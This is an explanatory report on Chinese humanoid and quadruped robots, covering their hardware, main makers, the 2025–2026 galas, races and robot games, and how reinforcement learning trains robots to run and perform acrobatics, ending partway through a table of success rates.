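# Chinese humanoid and quadruped robots: what they can do, what demonstrations show, and what state policy has achieved

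## What are these robots, and who makes them?

A humanoid robot has a head, a torso and two arms, and stands on two legs or, in some models, a wheeled base. A quadruped robot walks on four legs, and most people call it a robot dog. Both are forms of embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives, decides and acts in the physical world through a machine. Engineers have built both kinds of robot for decades. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Figures for the same year can differ, partly because some tallies leave out the machines on wheels.

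### The parts, and what each one limits

Each powered joint of a legged robot contains an electric motor, a set of gears and a sensor that measures the joint's angle. A motor small enough to fit inside a knee spins fast but weakly, and the gears convert this into slower, stronger motion. A high gear ratio lets the joint lift more but makes the leg stiff, so a hard landing can damage the gears. A low ratio lets the leg give on impact and move quickly, but the motor draws more current and produces more heat. Most robots that run and jump have low ratios, so heat limits how long they can sustain intense movement.

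What a robot can do also depends on how many joints it has. Unitree's G1, a humanoid about 132 cm tall and weighing about 35 kg, has six joints in each leg and five to seven in each arm, depending on the version. An arm needs at least six to put a hand at any angle anywhere within its reach, so the five-joint version cannot hold a tool in every position a person could.

Batteries limit working time. Unitree rates its consumer robot dog, the Go2, at two to four hours without a load, and its heavier industrial B2 at more than five. A two-legged robot uses energy even when standing still, because its motors have to keep correcting its balance. If the power fails, it falls over, whereas a conventional factory arm stops. According to Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* (2026), a falling robot can hit someone, drop what it is carrying, or damage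 its lithium battery and start a fire.

Most of these machines carry cameras and an inertial sensor, which measures tilt and acceleration. They often also carry lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Unitree's L2 lidar records 64,000 points a second at a range of up to 30 metres, with an accuracy of about two centimetres. That is plenty for avoiding a wall but far too coarse for pushing a plug into a socket, which needs close-up cameras and a sense of touch.

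The onboard computer usually comes from the American chip company Nvidia. UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first to receive its latest robot module, Jetson Thor, according to *Embodied AI* (2026), a report by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China. Jetson modules compute quickly but have relatively low memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read stored data. This limits the size of the neural network a robot can run fast enough on board. A larger network can run on a computer outside the robot, but then its commands arrive late, or not at all if the wireless connection drops.

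The compromises are clearest in the hands. Unitree sells a two-finger gripper that holds up to 20 kg, a three-finger hand with 33 touch sensors that holds about half a kilogram, and a five-finger hand with 20 joints and 94 touch sensors that holds 4.5 kg. Jiang, a Chinese standards official quoted in Robotics and Automation News (2026), listed dexterous hands, electronic skin, data, computing power and the models' ability to cope with new situations among the bottlenecks that keep humanoids out of ordinary households.

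### Moving, finding the way and handling objects

A robot that can do a backflip may be unable to plug in a cable. Moving the body, finding a route and handling objects are separate abilities, and skill in one is weak evidence of skill in the others.

Moving the body depends largely on the robot itself. Its makers know the weight of every limb and the strength of every motor, and the floor is usually hard and roughly flat. To navigate, a robot has to build a map from its sensor readings while working out where it is on that map, and it has to detect new obstacles, such as a trolley left in a corridor. Handling objects is harder to predict because an object's weight, softness and grip are often unknown until the fingers close, and an error of a few millimetres can make the attempt fail.

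By late 2025, Unitree had built its motion-control models into the robots it sold, but it had tested its general model for understanding and carrying out tasks only in pilots, including one in its own factory. MERICS found that carrying out tasks was a weakness across the Chinese industry, with humanoids struggling to assemble cables and insert small parts.

A single score for a whole robot can hide differences between its capabilities. *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator* (Jordan, Kraus and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, breaks a humanoid down into separate capabilities, each with its own maturity scale. In February 2026, China's industry ministry instead introduced a standards framework that includes five grades of robot intelligence, much like the levels carmakers use for self-driving. According to Robot Today, a robot keeps the same grade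 whatever job it does, whereas American and international standards assess a particular robot doing a particular task in a particular place. The Chinese framework also provides for measures of task success in each setting, which will probably be more informative to a buyer than the grade.

### How much a person does

An autonomous robot acts without a person's commands during the task. A description of a robot as autonomous should specify which functions it performs autonomously, because a robot can balance on its own while a person controls everything else.

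In scripted movement, an engineer fixes the sequence beforehand. The standard version of Unitree's G1 comes with built-in routines, so that its owner gives a command and the robot performs a dance. (Buyers who want to write their own software need a different version.)

Teleoperation means a person controls the robot from a distance, with a handset, a headset or a suit that captures the person's movements. When G1 robots boxed on Chinese television in May 2025, people at ringside steered them and triggered their punches.

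Nearly all current legged robots, including those that dance and box, balance on their own. A control policy, the learned program that turns sensor readings into movements, adjusts the joints many times a second. A person steering a Go2 with a handset only tells it to go forward or turn. If someone shoves the robot, the control policy places its feet to keep it upright.

A robot has autonomy over its route when a person sets the destination and software steers it there. The standard example is inspection, in which a robot dog with lidar walks around an electrical substation, avoids obstacles and photographs the instruments its operators have listed.

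The highest level of autonomy is a robot choosing its own actions, and there are few examples of it. In early 2026, Unitree used its own factory to test a model that assembled joint motors without a person guiding the arms, though people still chose the job.

Viewers can rarely tell these cases apart from a video, because a dance looks the same whether the robot is replaying a script or responding to the music. MERICS concluded that humanoids in corporate videos seldom act autonomously in real time, and that most follow a program or an operator. *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* (2026), a news report from December, gives a similar account of humanoids in general, but relies partly on MERICS for its evidence.

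### What "general-purpose" means

Unitree describes both its humanoids and its robot dogs as general-purpose, and China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) repeats the label. Here the term means that the robot is a platform a buyer could program for many jobs, much as a laptop can do many jobs once someone installs the software.

The stricter meaning is a robot that can do many different tasks, in places that nobody has prepared for it, without new programming for each. That can be tested:

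- Someone other than the maker picks the tasks and keeps them secret until the day.
- The rooms and objects are ones that did not appear in the robot's training.
- The robot gets an instruction in ordinary words, and no new code or training data.
- Observers record the success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed without help, and every intervention, which is any human act that rescues, resets or corrects the robot.

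No agreed number of tasks counts as "many", so generality is a matter of degree. A robot that can do ten chores in unfamiliar kitchens is more general than one that can do two.

Some impressive results fall outside this definition. AgiBot's G2 robot worked for eight hours without a break at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot unveils 5 new robot platforms* (2026). That is evidence of endurance in one factory, which may well be all a factory needs, but not of generality. Galbot's work is more relevant because the company aims to build robots that fetch and place objects entirely by themselves. But it has separate AI models for grasping, navigation and shops, and MERICS takes their narrow scope as a sign of how hard full autonomy is.

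### How the industry got here

Japanese laboratories led the early work on two-legged machines. In 1973, Waseda University completed WABOT-1, which many historians call the first full-size humanoid. Honda presented ASIMO in 2000. It could walk and climb stairs, and later run, but Honda never put it on general sale. In the United States, Boston Dynamics built BigDog, a four-legged load carrier with hydraulic legs driven by a petrol engine, in 2005. The company's humanoid Atlas, also hydraulic, followed in 2013. Hydraulics made these machines very strong, but also loud, expensive and prone to leaks.

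Electric motors made legged robots cheaper. During the 2010s, the Cheetah robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that electric legs could run and jump, while in China Wang Xingxing was building an electric robot dog called XDog. After briefly working at the drone maker DJI, Wang founded Unitree in 2016, aged 26, with two million yuan from an early investor. The company released its first product, Laikago, in 2017. By 2021 it was selling the Go1 to consumers for 16,000 yuan, roughly a thirtieth of what Boston Dynamics had asked for its electric quadruped, Spot, a year earlier. University laboratories could now afford to buy a legged robot and risk breaking it. Unitree then reused its motors and control software in a humanoid, the H1, which it launched in August 2023.

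There was a rush into humanoid robots that year. Large language models had led investors to think that robots might soon understand instructions, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Humanoid Robots* (2024) described generative AI replacing work that engineers had previously done by programming each task by hand. In November 2023, China's industry ministry issued a guidance document, *人形机器人创新发展指导意见*, which called for mass production by 2025 and for two or three companies with global influence. AgiBot and the H1 both came before the guidance, so it may have added to the rush but did not start it. By 2026, about 150 Chinese companies were making humanoids, according to a government count cited by MERICS.

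### The main makers

The consultancy Frost & Sullivan divides the uses of humanoids into entertainment, research and education, production work, and data collection, in which people guide the robots through tasks to produce training examples. Entertainment is the largest use, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Firms Dominate Global Humanoid Robot Revenue Ranking, Frost & Sullivan Says* (2026).

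**Unitree**, based in Hangzhou, sells robot dogs to consumers, laboratories, and industrial groups such as State Grid and PetroChina, which use them for inspection. Its humanoids go mainly to universities and research institutes, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. Humanoids brought in just over half of the company's revenue in 2025.

**AgiBot** began in Shanghai in February 2023. Its founders, Deng Taihua and Peng Zhihui, had both worked at Huawei, according to The Financial Express' *Chinese robot maker AgiBot plans Hong Kong IPO next year* (2025). It makes legged humanoids, wheeled robots and quadrupeds for customers including factories, schools and event organisers.

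**UBTech**, a Shenzhen company founded in 2012, makes humanoids, classroom robots and lawn mowers. Its Walker humanoids are in trials at electric-car factories, where they sort materials, inspect parts and do simple assembly.

**Galbot** makes a two-armed robot on a wheeled base for shops, warehouses and factories. Confusingly, its name is also G1.

**Leju**, founded in Shenzhen in 2016, makes a full-size humanoid, Kuavo, for universities, data-collection centres and industrial trials.

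**Booster** sells small humanoids to universities and developers, and teams use them in robot football. It is among the five largest makers by shipments but not by revenue, probably because its robots are cheap.

**EngineAI**, also in Shenzhen, sells humanoids to researchers and developers. The company was three years old when it filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Humanoid robot maker EngineAI files for a Hong Kong IPO*).

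**Fourier**, in Shanghai, started with rehabilitation machines for hospitals. It now also sells its GR series of humanoids to research laboratories, and it sees care work as a future market.

**Deep Robotics**, based in Hangzhou like Unitree, has made the Jueying line of robot dogs since 2017. Its customers are mostly power companies, industrial plants and emergency services.

The carmaker **XPeng** makes a humanoid called Iron, which navigates with algorithms from the company's self-driving cars. XPeng said in 2025 that Iron would first work as a guide and sales assistant.

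**Xiaomi**, which makes phones and cars, has sold its CyberDog quadrupeds to developers and enthusiasts. It showed a prototype humanoid, CyberOne, in 2022.

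## What happened in the best-known public demonstrations?

Most people know these robots from television and short videos. Some of the footage comes from timed races with published rules. The rest comes from stage shows and advertisements, where the producers chose what the audience would see.

### The Spring Festival Galas

In January 2025, 16 of Unitree's H1 humanoids danced beside human dancers at the Spring Festival Gala, the variety show that China's state broadcaster, CCTV, airs on the eve of the lunar new year. The robots twirled handkerchiefs, as in a northern folk dance. They moved in step with each other on a flat stage, following a routine that choreographers had set beforehand, and each robot kept its own balance. Unitree said that lidar helped them find their positions. China Daily's *Robots take center stage* (2026) called the debut "slightly awkward but undeniably charming".

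Unitree, Galbot, Noetix and Magic Atom supplied robots for the February 2026 gala. In the longest robot number, more than a dozen Unitree humanoids performed kung fu among child martial artists, with swords, staffs and nunchucks. At one point the robots imitated drunken boxing, fell backwards on purpose and got up. Unitree called the number fully autonomous. Since the sequence was fixed in advance, that can only mean that the robots balanced and found their places on stage without an operator. Noetix's robots appeared in a comedy sketch, and Galbot's appeared in a short film, which could have been edited from several takes.

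The second show was harder than the first, with running, somersaults and weapons instead of steps and handkerchiefs, but nobody scored either one. Viewers saw a single performance of each after long rehearsals, and neither CCTV nor the companies appear to have published how often the robots fell while rehearsing.

Similar routines now turn up well away from the gala. Six Unitree G1s danced at a concert by the pop singer Wang Leehom in Chengdu and finished with a Webster flip, a forward somersault from one foot. Lei Yonglin, who rents out robots in Changsha, told China Daily that a robot can pick up a new routine in 30 minutes through a software update. (The training that produces such an update takes far longer, and the next section explains it.)

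### The half marathon of April 2025

On 19 April 2025, about 20 teams entered humanoids in a half marathon in E-Town, an industrial zone in the south of Beijing. Robots and people covered the same 21.1 km of public road in separate lanes. The rules published by Chinese government media required a human shape and two legs, banned wheels, and allowed remote control or full autonomy. Teams could change batteries or swap one robot for another, as in a relay.

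According to Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, the clock kept running during battery changes, and replacing a robot added a penalty of at least ten minutes. The course had 14 turns of at least 90 degrees and surfaces that included cracked asphalt, stone slabs, grass and gravel.

The winner was Tiangong Ultra, a 1.8-metre-tall robot from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, a government-backed institute also called X-Humanoid. It took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds and needed three battery changes. It also fell once because of a battery failure, X-Humanoid's chief technology officer told Asia Times. The robot followed a person who ran ahead with a signalling device on his lower back, rather than finding its own way round the course, according to Bloomberg's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025). Operators with joysticks ran beside most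 of the other robots, and some were on leashes.

Reports differ on how many robots finished the Beijing half marathon. Bloomberg counted four out of 21 inside the time limit, while Yicai's *World's First Android Half Marathon in Beijing Sparks Investor Interest* counted six that covered the whole distance. The two extra robots probably finished late. According to a Chinese government science newspaper, Xingzhe No. 2 came third and was the only robot to finish without changing its battery. Asia Times gives the robot's time as 4 hours and 50 minutes, which would exceed the limit of 4 hours and 10 minutes reported by CCTV.

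The failures were varied:

- One robot's head fell off and rolled along the ground.
- A large robot with fans attached to its arms lost control and crashed into the barrier between the robots and the human runners.
- Huan Huan, a robot in plastic-looking armour, collapsed soon after the start and scattered pieces of it on the track.
- Little Giant, a 75 cm machine built by students, paused when smoke came out of its head. Its team had planned to run only the first three miles.
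- A Noetix N2 crossed the line third but dropped to fourth, because its team had used three substitutes and collected more than an hour in penalties.

The most widely shared clip showed a Unitree G1 collapsing at the start of the Beijing half marathon. Unitree said that it had not entered the race and that a third-party team had mishandled the robot, according to TechNode's *Beijing hosts world's first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025). Bloomberg reports that Unitree also said the customer was not using its algorithms. This defence is plausible because a robot's balance depends on its control policy as much as on its motors, but it also means that buying a G1 does not guarantee the performance in Unitree's videos.

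### The half marathon of April 2026

A year later, more than 100 teams took part. The organisers now wanted robots that could find their own way, so they multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2 and left autonomous robots' times unchanged. According to *从能跑能跳到能干活,2026机器人半马释放产业升级信号* (Li, 2026), people could intervene with an autonomous robot in only four situations, but Li does not list them. About 40% of the teams chose autonomous navigation. The time limit was 3 hours and 40 minutes, according to China Daily (2026).

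Robots from Honor, a company better known for phones, took the first three places. All three were versions of one model, called Lightning or Flash in English reports. It has 95 cm legs and uses liquid cooling to counter the motor heat that limits most running robots.

A remotely controlled Lightning finished first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds (CGTN, 2026). Its time was then multiplied by 1.2, to about 57 minutes and 59 seconds, so the title went to an autonomous Lightning that had taken 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Two more autonomous Honor robots followed in about 51 and 53 minutes, according to WYSU (2026), an American public radio station.

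The Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo had set the human world record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds in Lisbon the month before. All four Honor robots finished in less time, although the remotely controlled one's adjusted time was slower than Kiplimo's once the organisers had applied the coefficient. The winning time comes from a WeChat post by the organisers, according to PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* (2026).

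The winning robot may have had help from people. Yang (2026), in *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon*, reported that the winning Lightning hit a barricade in the final sprint, fell, and finished after "adjustments by staff". Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) also describes a late fall and people helping the robot up. However, the Chinese business site 36Kr reported that the robot that fell was the remotely controlled one. If Yang is right, people intervened in the record run, which matters little for judging the robot's speed but a good deal for judging whether it ran autonomously.

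Tiangong Ultra navigated the course without human intervention this time and finished in about an hour and a quarter, according to Li, Tao and Chen (2026). They also saw far fewer falls than the year before. Some robots lost an arm or froze, but recovered quickly or shut themselves down. WYSU reported that one robot fell at the start and another hit a barrier.

Neither Li nor Li and colleagues report how many robots finished the race or how often the leaders changed batteries, though both covered it at length. Those were two of the most informative facts about the 2025 race.

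The day before, the organisers also held an obstacle contest on a 3,500-square-metre site that simulated an earthquake, a flood and a fire. Humanoids, quadrupeds and robots with wheeled legs competed in separate groups over a total of 17 obstacles. X-Humanoid's Tiangong 3.0 won with the most points while operating autonomously. The obstacles it cleared included swinging pendulums and a door that it broke through. The contest was closer to rescue work than a road race is, but the organisers had built the course for robots.

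### The World Humanoid Robot Games

Beijing held the first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025, with 280 teams and more than 500 robots. Tiangong won the 100 metres in 21.50 seconds, and Wang (2025), in *Guangdong humanoid robots sprint to victory at Beijing world games*, noted that it was the only competitor running without remote control. Falls were common. Football robots collided and fell in a heap, and in the 1,500 metres one runner fell and another kept going with a broken arm.

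The second World Humanoid Robot Games ran from 22 to 26 August 2026 at the indoor National Speed Skating Oval. They drew 2,056 robots from 666 teams, according to Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026). Organisers required most of the sports robots to act fully autonomously. People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) lists the exceptions as "the 100-meter and 400-meter obstacle races", so it is unclear whether the flat 100 metres was also exempt.

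That sprint produced the most famous result of the week. Several teams had entered the same model, Tiangong Ultra, and in the preliminary rounds three of them ran 9.39, 9.34 and 9.32 seconds, as Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) reported. Usain Bolt's world record is 9.58. Tiangong Ultra then ran 8.86 seconds on the Tuesday and 8.64 in Wednesday's final. Honor's Lightning managed 8.94. (Lightning had also run 9.32 seconds, but Majumdar (2026), in *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record*, described that as a practice race.)

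The robots were much worse at stopping than at running. The robot lost its balance and crashed after the 9.39-second run, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). In the final, several runners, including the champion, hit a padded barrier beyond the finish line. Sparks flew from some of them, and staff sprayed the fallen machines with fire extinguishers. Nearly all the runners left on stretchers, according to Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026).

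Tiangong Ultra could cover 100 metres faster than any person, but the final did not test what it did after the finish line. Its time is also only loosely comparable with Bolt's, because a human sprinter's official time includes the delay in reacting to the gun, and early reports of the 9.39-second run did not explain how the robots started, how officials timed them or how much the robots did on their own, as humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra clocks 9.39 seconds in 100 metre sprint* (2026) pointed out.

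The 4 × 100 metres relay got less attention but is more revealing. Team Tiangong was the only team to complete the race and reach the final, and its winning time was 4 minutes and 11.44 seconds. A single Tiangong Ultra had run 400 metres in 38.15 seconds. Most of the difference presumably came from passing the baton, because two large robots had to meet at speed on a track 2.1 metres wide without colliding. A team member told Global Times that robots following preset paths could easily have run into each other.

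At the opening ceremony, a Galbot humanoid called Xingzai played tennis against Zheng Jie, a former professional. People's Daily reported that the robot made its own decisions, fell once, got up and kept playing. Returning a human opponent's shots requires the robot to keep reacting, so this was a harder test of perception than a dance, but the newspaper didn't report the score or how many balls Xingzai returned.

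Another 21 events imitated work in homes, hotels, shops, factories and emergencies. Tasks could last 20 to 30 minutes. In one, a robot had to unplug charging connectors, charge three vehicles and put the connectors back within half an hour. In the household event, robots tidied objects, handled clothes and had to return to an interrupted task after a new instruction. Teams could still use teleoperation here, but it counted for half as much as autonomous operation.

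Galbot won the home, restaurant and retail events. In a separate contest for robot hands, competitors weighed powder, opened lids and picked up beans with tweezers, and AgiBot's OmniHand took seven of the eight gold medals. A team from LinkerBot, which makes robot hands, won the power-tool event by fitting 18 screws in five minutes without human intervention.

A gold medal shows only that a team did better than its rivals. The Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) says that "many" robots arranged nameplates, printed documents and shredded paper autonomously, but does not say how many tried. The organisers released more than 2,500 hours of data from training, preparation and competition, which could eventually help outsiders work out some of the missing numbers. Two days after the closing ceremony, the Chinese military's newspaper called for moving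 the technology into training for robotic "combatants", according to AsiaOne's *From dance floor to war* (2026).

### The World Robot Conference

The World Robot Conference, a trade fair that Beijing hosts every August, had about 220 exhibitors and 1,500 products in 2025. Global Times reported 373 exhibitors, more than 3,000 products and 311 new models at an August 2026 robot show that was probably the same conference.

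These figures measure the industry's size and suggest that it grew quickly, but they do not measure what the robots can do. Each exhibitor chooses its own task and arranges its own stand, usually with engineers nearby, and there is no common test or referee. A robot sorting medicine boxes at a fair may be working autonomously and well, but a visitor who watches for five minutes cannot tell how often someone has to reset it.

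### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The races allow a more exact comparison because the distances stayed the same. The table uses results reported by Global Times and by Li and colleagues.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Half marathon: teams | about 20 | more than 100 |
| Half marathon: share navigating autonomously | almost none | about 40% |
| Half marathon: winning time | 2:40:42 | 50:26 |
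| Half marathon: Tiangong Ultra | 2:40:42 | about 1:15:00 |
| Games: number of events | 26 | 51 |
| Games: 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s |
| Games: 400 metres | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s |
| Games: 1,500 metres | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 |
| Games: standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m |
| Games: standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m |

Winning times in the running events fell to between a third and a half of what they had been, far too large a change to be explained by luck or a favourable surface. More than one machine was this fast. In the 400-metre final, three Lightning robots finished within two seconds of the winning Tiangong Ultra, and all four beat the human record of 43.03 seconds.

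The improvement came from better hardware as well as better software. Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at X-Humanoid, told People's Daily that his team's robot joints had produced 300 newton-metres of torque the year before and that stronger ones had since become common across the industry. He also credited lighter materials, better control and batteries that discharge faster. The 2026 Tiangong Ultra is therefore a different machine from the 2025 one, and some of the progress came from building robots specifically to run.

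The half marathons also followed different routes. The 2025 race started at Nanhaizi Park, while the 2026 race finished there, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). Both courses had slopes and mixed surfaces, so the change of route probably explains little of the nearly two-hour improvement.

Autonomy has grown, though the growth is harder to measure. Operators steered nearly every robot in the 2025 half marathon, and a year later about 40% of the teams competed without them. Cui Jie, who refereed the high jump at both Games, told Global Times that many events had previously relied on remote control and that more robots now competed autonomously, especially in running. In most cases, the autonomy is limited to navigating a marked course.

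The available results don't allow a firm comparison of reliability. Reporters saw fewer falls in the second half marathon, which is some evidence of improvement, but there is no completion rate to compare with the four or six finishers out of 21 in 2025. The work events at the Games have medal tables but no published success rates.

### Unitree's videos

Around 17 August 2026, days before the second Games, Unitree presented a humanoid called Superman. The company said the robot could reach 12.66 metres per second and jump 2 metres from a standing start. Usain Bolt's top speed was a little over 12 metres per second, so the claimed speed would exceed that of any human sprinter.

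Unitree did not publish a detailed test protocol. TechNode's *Unitree says its new humanoid reaches 12.66 m/s and jumps 2 meters* (2026) noted the lack of information about payload, running surface and repeatability, and added that the figures did not mean the robot was in commercial production. Other useful details would be how long Superman held its top speed, how many attempts it needed and whether it could stop afterwards.

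Unitree's claimed speed is still believable. Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, an average of 11.6 metres per second from a standing start, so its peak speed was higher. Robots at the Games also jumped well over 2 metres, although officials there and Unitree's engineers may have measured height differently. These public results make Unitree's claim more likely to be true, but they come from other companies' robots.

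The second video, from October 2026, showed the H2-X, which Unitree also calls the "Kung Fu Legend Guardian". In the video, the robot performs martial-arts moves, shields a person from an attacker, lifts the front of a car with its hands and responds to a staged traffic accident. Unitree said the robot can run for up to eight hours, compared with three for the standard H2, according to Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian'* (2026).

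That article does not say whether the H2-X recognised the attack on its own or an operator told it when to step in. Lifting the front of a car takes considerable force, but much less than the car's full weight, because the rear wheels carry the rest. A useful rescue robot would also have to find a safe place to grip and notice if the car began to roll or the lift was hurting the person underneath.

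Global Times does not report the car's weight, the number of takes, or what the robot would be doing for those eight hours. The activity matters because a humanoid uses far less energy standing guard than fighting or lifting.

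## How do robots learn to run, dance and box?

Robots that dance or do martial arts usually learn by motion tracking, in which engineers give the robot a reference movement and train it to reproduce that movement while keeping its balance. Nearly all the training happens in a simulator, and MERICS notes that Unitree trains its robots in complex actions this way. A robot can learn to run from a recording of a runner. Engineers can also train it without a recording by rewarding it for moving at a speed they set, which is the usual method for robot dogs.

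### From a recording to a control policy

The reference usually comes from a person in a motion-capture studio, though an animator can also draw one. Many research groups use the same public collections. One collection, LAFAN1, has 40 recordings, each several minutes long, of people dancing, fighting, sprinting, falling and getting up.

Software then fits the recording to the robot's body. A G1 is much shorter than most adults and its joints bend less freely, so a copied pose may put a foot below the floor or make it slide when it should stay planted. *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* (2026) corrected the sliding by calculating the contact forces between foot and floor. The resulting control policy's median position error fell from 106 to 86 mm on one measure and stayed at about 30 mm on another.

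The next step is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The control policy is a neural network whose outputs are random at first, so the simulated robot falls over immediately. The simulator runs thousands of copies of the robot, each attempting the movement, and scores them at every moment. A training algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions that scored better than expected become more likely, and the copies try again.

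*Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) ran 5,680 simulated copies of a robot at once on a single graphics card, using about 3.5 hours of recorded movement. Even if the simulation ran only in real time, an hour of it would give almost eight months of practice. *UniAct* (2025) ran 16,384 copies.

Robots can learn difficult movements more easily if training controls where each attempt starts and ends. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) started attempts at different points in the recording, so that a simulated character could practise landing a flip before it had learned to take off. They also ended an attempt as soon as the character fell, so that no training time was wasted while it lay on the floor. In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) also made the robot practise the seconds where it failed most often. This allowed it to complete three long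 recordings in simulation after 8,000 to 10,000 rounds of training, when it had previously failed even after 30,000.

### What the control policy calculates

*Extreme-RGMT* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set of inputs for a G1's control policy. The policy receives the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's rotation speed, the angle and speed of every joint, and its own recent commands. It also receives a short stretch of the reference movement, from 0.2 seconds in the past to 0.2 seconds in the future. None of these inputs is a camera image, so the robot can do a backflip without any information about who or what is nearby.

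The output is 29 target angles, one for each joint, and the control policy updates them 50 times a second. A simpler motor controller turns each target into a torque, or turning force, 500 times a second:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target. The second resists movement, as a shock absorber does.

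The motor data in *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) give the G1's knee a stiffness of about 99 newton-metres per radian and a damping of about 6.3 newton-metre-seconds per radian. When the knee is 0.3 radians (17 degrees) short of its target and moving towards it at 2 radians per second, the spring term is 99 × 0.3 = 29.7 and the damping term is 6.3 × 2 = 12.6, so the motor applies 29.7 − 12.6 = 17.1 newton-metres. If the knee is still moving at that speed when it is 0.1 radians from the target, the torque is 9.9 − 12.6 = −2.7 newton-metres, and the motor brakes.

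The robot's weight pushes against the "spring", so the joint often doesn't reach its target angle. To get enough force, the control policy learns to aim past the angle it needs. Liao and colleagues chose fairly soft joints because stiff ones amplify sensor noise and absorb impacts poorly. Unitree's default stiffness for the same knee is 300, according to *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025). With that setting and the default damping of 6, the motor in the first example would apply 78 newton-metres instead of 17.

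The reward measures how closely the robot matches the reference. For the position of its body parts, Wang and colleagues use

reward = exp(−d² / 0.3²)

where d is the typical distance, in metres, between where the body parts are and where they should be. A perfect match earns 1. An error of 10 cm earns 0.89, 30 cm earns 0.37 and 60 cm earns only 0.02. The robot therefore loses little for small deviations, which it needs in order to keep its balance, but gains almost nothing from a movement that only vaguely resembles the original. Similar terms score the direction and speed of each body part. The robot loses points for jerky commands, for pushing a joint to its limit and for hitting itself.

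### Preparing for real hardware

Running a control policy on a physical robot after training it in simulation is called sim-to-real transfer. The main danger is that the control policy comes to depend on details that are true only in the simulator, such as the exact weight of the torso. Engineers therefore change those details from one attempt to the next. Ma and colleagues used these ranges, among others:

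- The friction coefficient of the floor varied from 0.10, about as slippery as ice, to 1.75.
- The body was up to 3 kg lighter or 6 kg heavier than the real robot's.
- The motors were up to 20% weaker or stronger.
- Something pushed the robot every one to three seconds.

Wang and colleagues also delayed the robot's response to each command by up to 15 milliseconds, because real electronics take time to respond.

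Training a control policy to cope with too wide a range of floors and motors tends to make it move too cautiously for a somersault. Liao and colleagues varied only the friction, the joints' zero positions and the torso's centre of mass, and added pushes. They attribute their results partly to modelling the robot accurately instead of adding more variation. Wang and colleagues first trained with moderate variation, then added a second network that learned small corrections under rougher conditions.

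Flips are also limited by the motors. The G1's knee can produce 111 newton-metres of torque at up to 14.5 radians per second, but the available torque falls to zero at 22.7. If the simulator ignores this decline, the robot practises with torque that its real motors can't produce. When Wang and colleagues trained without this limit, the real robot performed flips inconsistently and failed at other acrobatics every time. Adding the limit alone made the flips stable. The other acrobatics also needed more variation in training and a penalty for heavy braking at the knees, which can trip the robot's electrical protection.

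Engineers can then copy the finished network onto the robot without further training. In Wang and colleagues' system, the G1's onboard computer calculates each set of commands in about 10 milliseconds, half the time available.

### From walking dogs to acrobatics

The early work came from two separate fields, computer animation and robotics. *DeepMimic*, an animation project, produced cartwheels and spin kicks only in simulation. Meanwhile, roboticists were using reinforcement learning to make quadrupeds walk. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), the Swiss robot ANYmal crossed mud, snow, rubble and running water, none of which had been included in its training. It used no cameras and relied on sensing the movement of its own body and legs.

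Two years later, *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) gave the robot a view of the ground ahead. The researchers first trained a "teacher" network that had perfect information about the simulated terrain. A second network then learned to imitate the teacher using only the kind of imperfect data a real robot's sensors provide.

Researchers brought the two lines of work together on humanoids. According to Liao and colleagues, several earlier systems had achieved high-quality movement on real robots, but each control policy handled only one short sequence. Their method used the same settings for every movement and could learn movements from recordings about three minutes long. The team, based at Berkeley and Stanford in the US, tested 29 difficult clips on a Chinese robot, the G1, including two cartwheels in a row and a jump with a full turn. Wang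 and colleagues in China later used the method to train their specialist control policies.

Liao and colleagues did not give a success rate for the G1's movements in their 2025 paper. They said the robot could repeat some movements five times in a row, but that it occasionally failed when its estimate of its own position drifted, for example while getting up from the ground.

By 2026, a single control policy could perform many acrobatic movements. Wang and colleagues trained a specialist policy for each movement, then trained one large network to imitate all the specialists. This kept the robot from settling on an average style and failing at the hardest movements, a common problem when one policy is trained on everything at once.

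### How often the robots succeed

Wang and colleagues tested their control policy on a physical G1 in 157 attempts at 24 movements. An attempt counted as a success if nobody intervened and the robot's safety systems did not stop it.

| Type of movement | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and rolls | 55 | 53 | 96% |
| Martial arts | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| Handsprings | 35 | 31 | 89% |
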